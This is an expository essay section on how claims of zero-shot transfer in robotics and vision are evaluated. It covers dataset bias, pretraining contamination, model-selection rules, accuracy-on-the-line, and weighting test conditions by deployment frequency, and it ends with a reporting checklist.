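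Recombination is still worth testing, since Zhou and colleagues' policies failed at tasks made entirely of familiar parts. But handling new combinations is different from handling new objects, and Stoler and colleagues found it much easier for forecasters. The comparison in *RoboScape-R* also has a confound. Tang and colleagues explain that a policy trains in several scenes in the world model but in only one in the physics simulator. Part of the 37.5 points may therefore come from more varied training rather than the new kind of reward.

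The same question arises for robot bodies. In *WestWorld*, Wang, Kong and colleagues (2026) trained a dynamics model on data from 80 simulated environments and nine collections of recordings from real robot arms. They tested it zero-shot on the simulated one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and a Franka arm. Its average error was 21%, 19% and 36% lower, respectively, than that of the best competing model on each.

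How impressive this result is depends on the other bodies in the training data. Hoppers and walkers are common bodies in simulated control, so 80 simulated environments probably include some that resemble the test bodies. In that case, the model would have had to adjust to different masses, proportions or joints, but not to hopping. Wang and colleagues give the model a description of how each robot's parts connect, because the design assumes that robots with similar connections move in similar ways. Removing every one-legged body from the training data and testing on Hopper again would show how much the result depends on similar bodies.

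Calling a test domain "unseen" is therefore informative only alongside a description of the most similar training data. For an unseen city, that might be data from a suburb ten kilometres away, and for an unseen mug, images of a mug in another colour.

### Datasets that give themselves away

A new dataset can also have recognisable features of its own, as Torralba and Efros showed by training a classifier to name the dataset a picture came from. Liu and He (2024) repeated the experiment with modern networks and much larger datasets in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*. They used three collections of internet images, all meant to be general. On images it hadn't trained on, a network named the right collection 84.7% of the time, against 33.3% for chance. A network did no better than chance when the three sets were random parts of a single collection, which suggests that the first network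 had learned real differences between the collections.

Larger and more varied datasets still had these signatures. A model can use them as shortcuts during training. If one driving dataset has a slightly blue tint and mostly empty roads, a network trained on several datasets can learn to predict light traffic from the tint. Three datasets from the same city are therefore more than one domain, although they provide no evidence about other cities.

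### Test domains in the pretraining data

Most recent robot policies start from a network already trained on internet images and text, which may include the test domain. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with CLIP in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. CLIP had become known for recognising objects in sketches and paintings as well as in photographs. Its training data came from the internet, which is full of sketches and paintings, but researchers often treated this ability as generalisation to new domains.

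Mayilvahanan and colleagues filtered a large public collection of captioned images into two subsets, one with only natural photographs and one with only renditions, such as drawings. They trained new CLIP models on each. The models trained only on photographs did much worse on renditions, so much of CLIP's apparent generalisation came from training on pictures in the same style.

An earlier study by Mayilvahanan and several of the same colleagues removed only the training images that most resembled the test images, and CLIP still did well. Together, the two results suggest that making a domain new requires removing its whole style from the training data, not just near-copies of the test images.

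Whether a test domain is unseen for a robot depends on which part of the policy the claim is about. A policy built on a network trained on internet data has probably been trained on thousands of pictures of kitchens and funnels, but perhaps never on a robot arm picking up a funnel. Internet data helped π0.5 pick out kinds of objects that were absent from its robot data. Calling such objects "unseen" is inaccurate unless the claim is limited to the robot data.

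People outside the company that built a closed model cannot check whether its training data included the test material. GPT-6 Astra got a high score on standard LIBERO without further training, but LIBERO's tasks, code and demonstrations have been public since 2023, so the model may have been trained on some of them. The score shows what the model can do on those tasks, but it is weak evidence of how well the model would do on unfamiliar ones. Testers can avoid most of this problem by inventing tasks after the model's release, as the operators in *RoboColosseum* did.

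### Choosing among trained versions

A model's builders can also give it information about the test domain through the choices they make. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) argued that a method for generalising to new domains is incomplete without a rule for choosing among trained versions. They built DomainBed, a set of seven image benchmarks, and compared three rules. The first picks the version that scores best on held-out images from the training domains. The second leaves out each training domain in turn and picks the settings that work best on the missing domains. The third uses images from the test domain.

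The choice of rule can decide which method scores best. In one benchmark, which uses coloured digits, the link between colour and label changes from domain to domain. With the first rule, ordinary training and invariant risk minimization (the method of Arjovsky and colleagues) both scored about 52%. With the third, invariant risk minimization scored about 68% and ordinary training about 58%. A paper that used the third rule would have reported a ten-point advantage that a user without labels from the new domain could not have obtained. When all methods were tuned with equal care, none in the original comparison clearly beat ordinary training across the benchmarks as a whole.

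The second rule matches real use most closely, but it requires enough domains to hold one out. A builder with recordings from three cities would have to choose settings using models trained on only two of them.

Picking the best of several versions by test score also inflates the reported result more when there are few test domains. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a policy that are all equally good on average, and each version's performance varies from site to site with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the team reports the version with the best average over three sites, the result will be about 5 points too high, even with thousands of trials per site. Over 30 sites, it would be less than 2 points too high. The same bias can affect a whole field, because many teams have tuned their methods on the same few towns and datasets, and people build on the methods that did well there.

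### Does a better score at home mean a better score away?

If accuracy in the training domain reliably predicted accuracy elsewhere, much of this difficulty would disappear. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) presented evidence for this. The study compared many image models on their original test sets and on shifted ones, including new photographs of familiar classes, satellite images from later years and images from wildlife cameras in new locations. It also included a simulated task of estimating an object's orientation, which is close to what a robot arm needs. Models with higher accuracy on the original test usually had higher accuracy on the shifted one. On a plot of the two accuracies, with the axes rescaled in a standard way, the models usually fell close to a straight line.

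Even when models fall on the line, accuracy on the shifted test is often much lower for every model. Finding the line still requires data from the target domain, because someone has to test a few models there. After that, a builder could predict how a new model would do in the target domain from its score in the source domain.

Miller and colleagues also found that the relationship was much weaker for images of tissue from different hospitals and for some artificial image distortions.

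The results from robotics and driving are mixed too. The ranking of mapping methods hardly changed when researchers tested them on streets outside the training set. But UniDepth V1 led a newer depth model on two familiar benchmarks and fell far behind it on a third. On LIBERO, π0.5 beat the reasoning model of Tang, Zhang and colleagues on the standard tasks but lost to it when the tasks changed.

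Domain generalisation benchmarks are meant to show whether a model relies on shortcuts that will fail in a new domain. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) question whether they do in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* If a shortcut still works in the test domain, the models that use it most will score best in both the training and test domains, and plotting one score against the other will give a line. Salaudeen and colleagues derive the conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on shortcuts, and show that the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the popular benchmarks they examined still show the line, which suggests that those benchmarks can't detect reliance on shortcuts.

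In the earlier braking example, the predictor that relies on the dip of the car's nose would again score highest in any city with a similar mix of cars, so accuracy in the home city would seem to predict accuracy elsewhere. Testing in ten more cities where cars have ordinary suspension would only strengthen this wrong conclusion.

Miller and colleagues' finding is still useful despite this argument. If most of the cities a company might enter have ordinary suspension, home accuracy is a good guide to most of them, and the company can reasonably use it to choose between two forecasters. But it is a poor guide to the other cities, and the company can't tell from home data which kind it is about to enter. By the same argument, ordinary training may have matched the specialised methods on DomainBed partly because using the shortcuts those methods try to avoid didn't lower accuracy on many of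 the benchmarks.

### Weighting the test by what deployment meets

Since no test covers every kind of novelty, evaluators have to decide how much each kind should count. Felix and Yanase (2026), in *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume*, propose weighting test conditions by how often they appear in user requests. They divide held-out tests into a new object in a familiar environment, a familiar task in a new environment, a new task in a familiar environment, and "an unseen combination of task and environment". They rank the last as the hardest, which suggests that both the task and the environment are new, though the phrase could also mean that both are familiar but never appeared together.

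The weights can matter as much as the robot. Here is an invented robot with two groups of users:

| | Success rate | Share of requests, group A | Share of requests, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New object, familiar room | 80% | 60% | 10% |
| Familiar task, new room | 70% | 25% | 20% |
| New task, familiar room | 30% | 10% | 40% |
| New task, new room | 20% | 5% | 30% |
| Weighted success rate | | 70% | 40% |

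A simple average of the four conditions would give 50%, which is wrong for both groups. Such an average also weights each kind of task, usually by how many tasks of that kind the benchmark's designers happened to write.

Nobody has tested the proposal yet, and Felix and Yanase work for a company that is developing its own robot platform. Requests are also an imperfect measure of need, because people stop asking for things a robot does badly. Weighting by frequency is wrong when the rare failures are the serious ones. A car that handles every ordinary trip but drives into a flooded lane once a year would score almost perfectly. The success rate for each condition should therefore appear next to the weighted average.

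The proposal also includes a formula for training data that applies to tests. If a situation occurs at a share q of sites, the chance that K randomly chosen sites all lack it is (1 − q)^K. A hazard found at one site in 20 therefore has an 86% chance of being absent from three randomly chosen test sites and a 51% chance of being absent from 13.

A sound claim of zero-shot transfer would report at least the following:

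- how many test domains there were, who chose them and how
- the success rate or error in each domain, with the number of trials behind it
- an interval that treats domains as the sample, or objects or tasks if the claim is about those
- the nearest thing to each test domain in the training data, including pretraining data, or a statement that nobody outside the company can check
- how many versions the team tried, and what data it used to choose the final one
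- the rule for stopping the trials, fixed before the first one
- the results of a simple rule and of a model trained on the target, in the same domains
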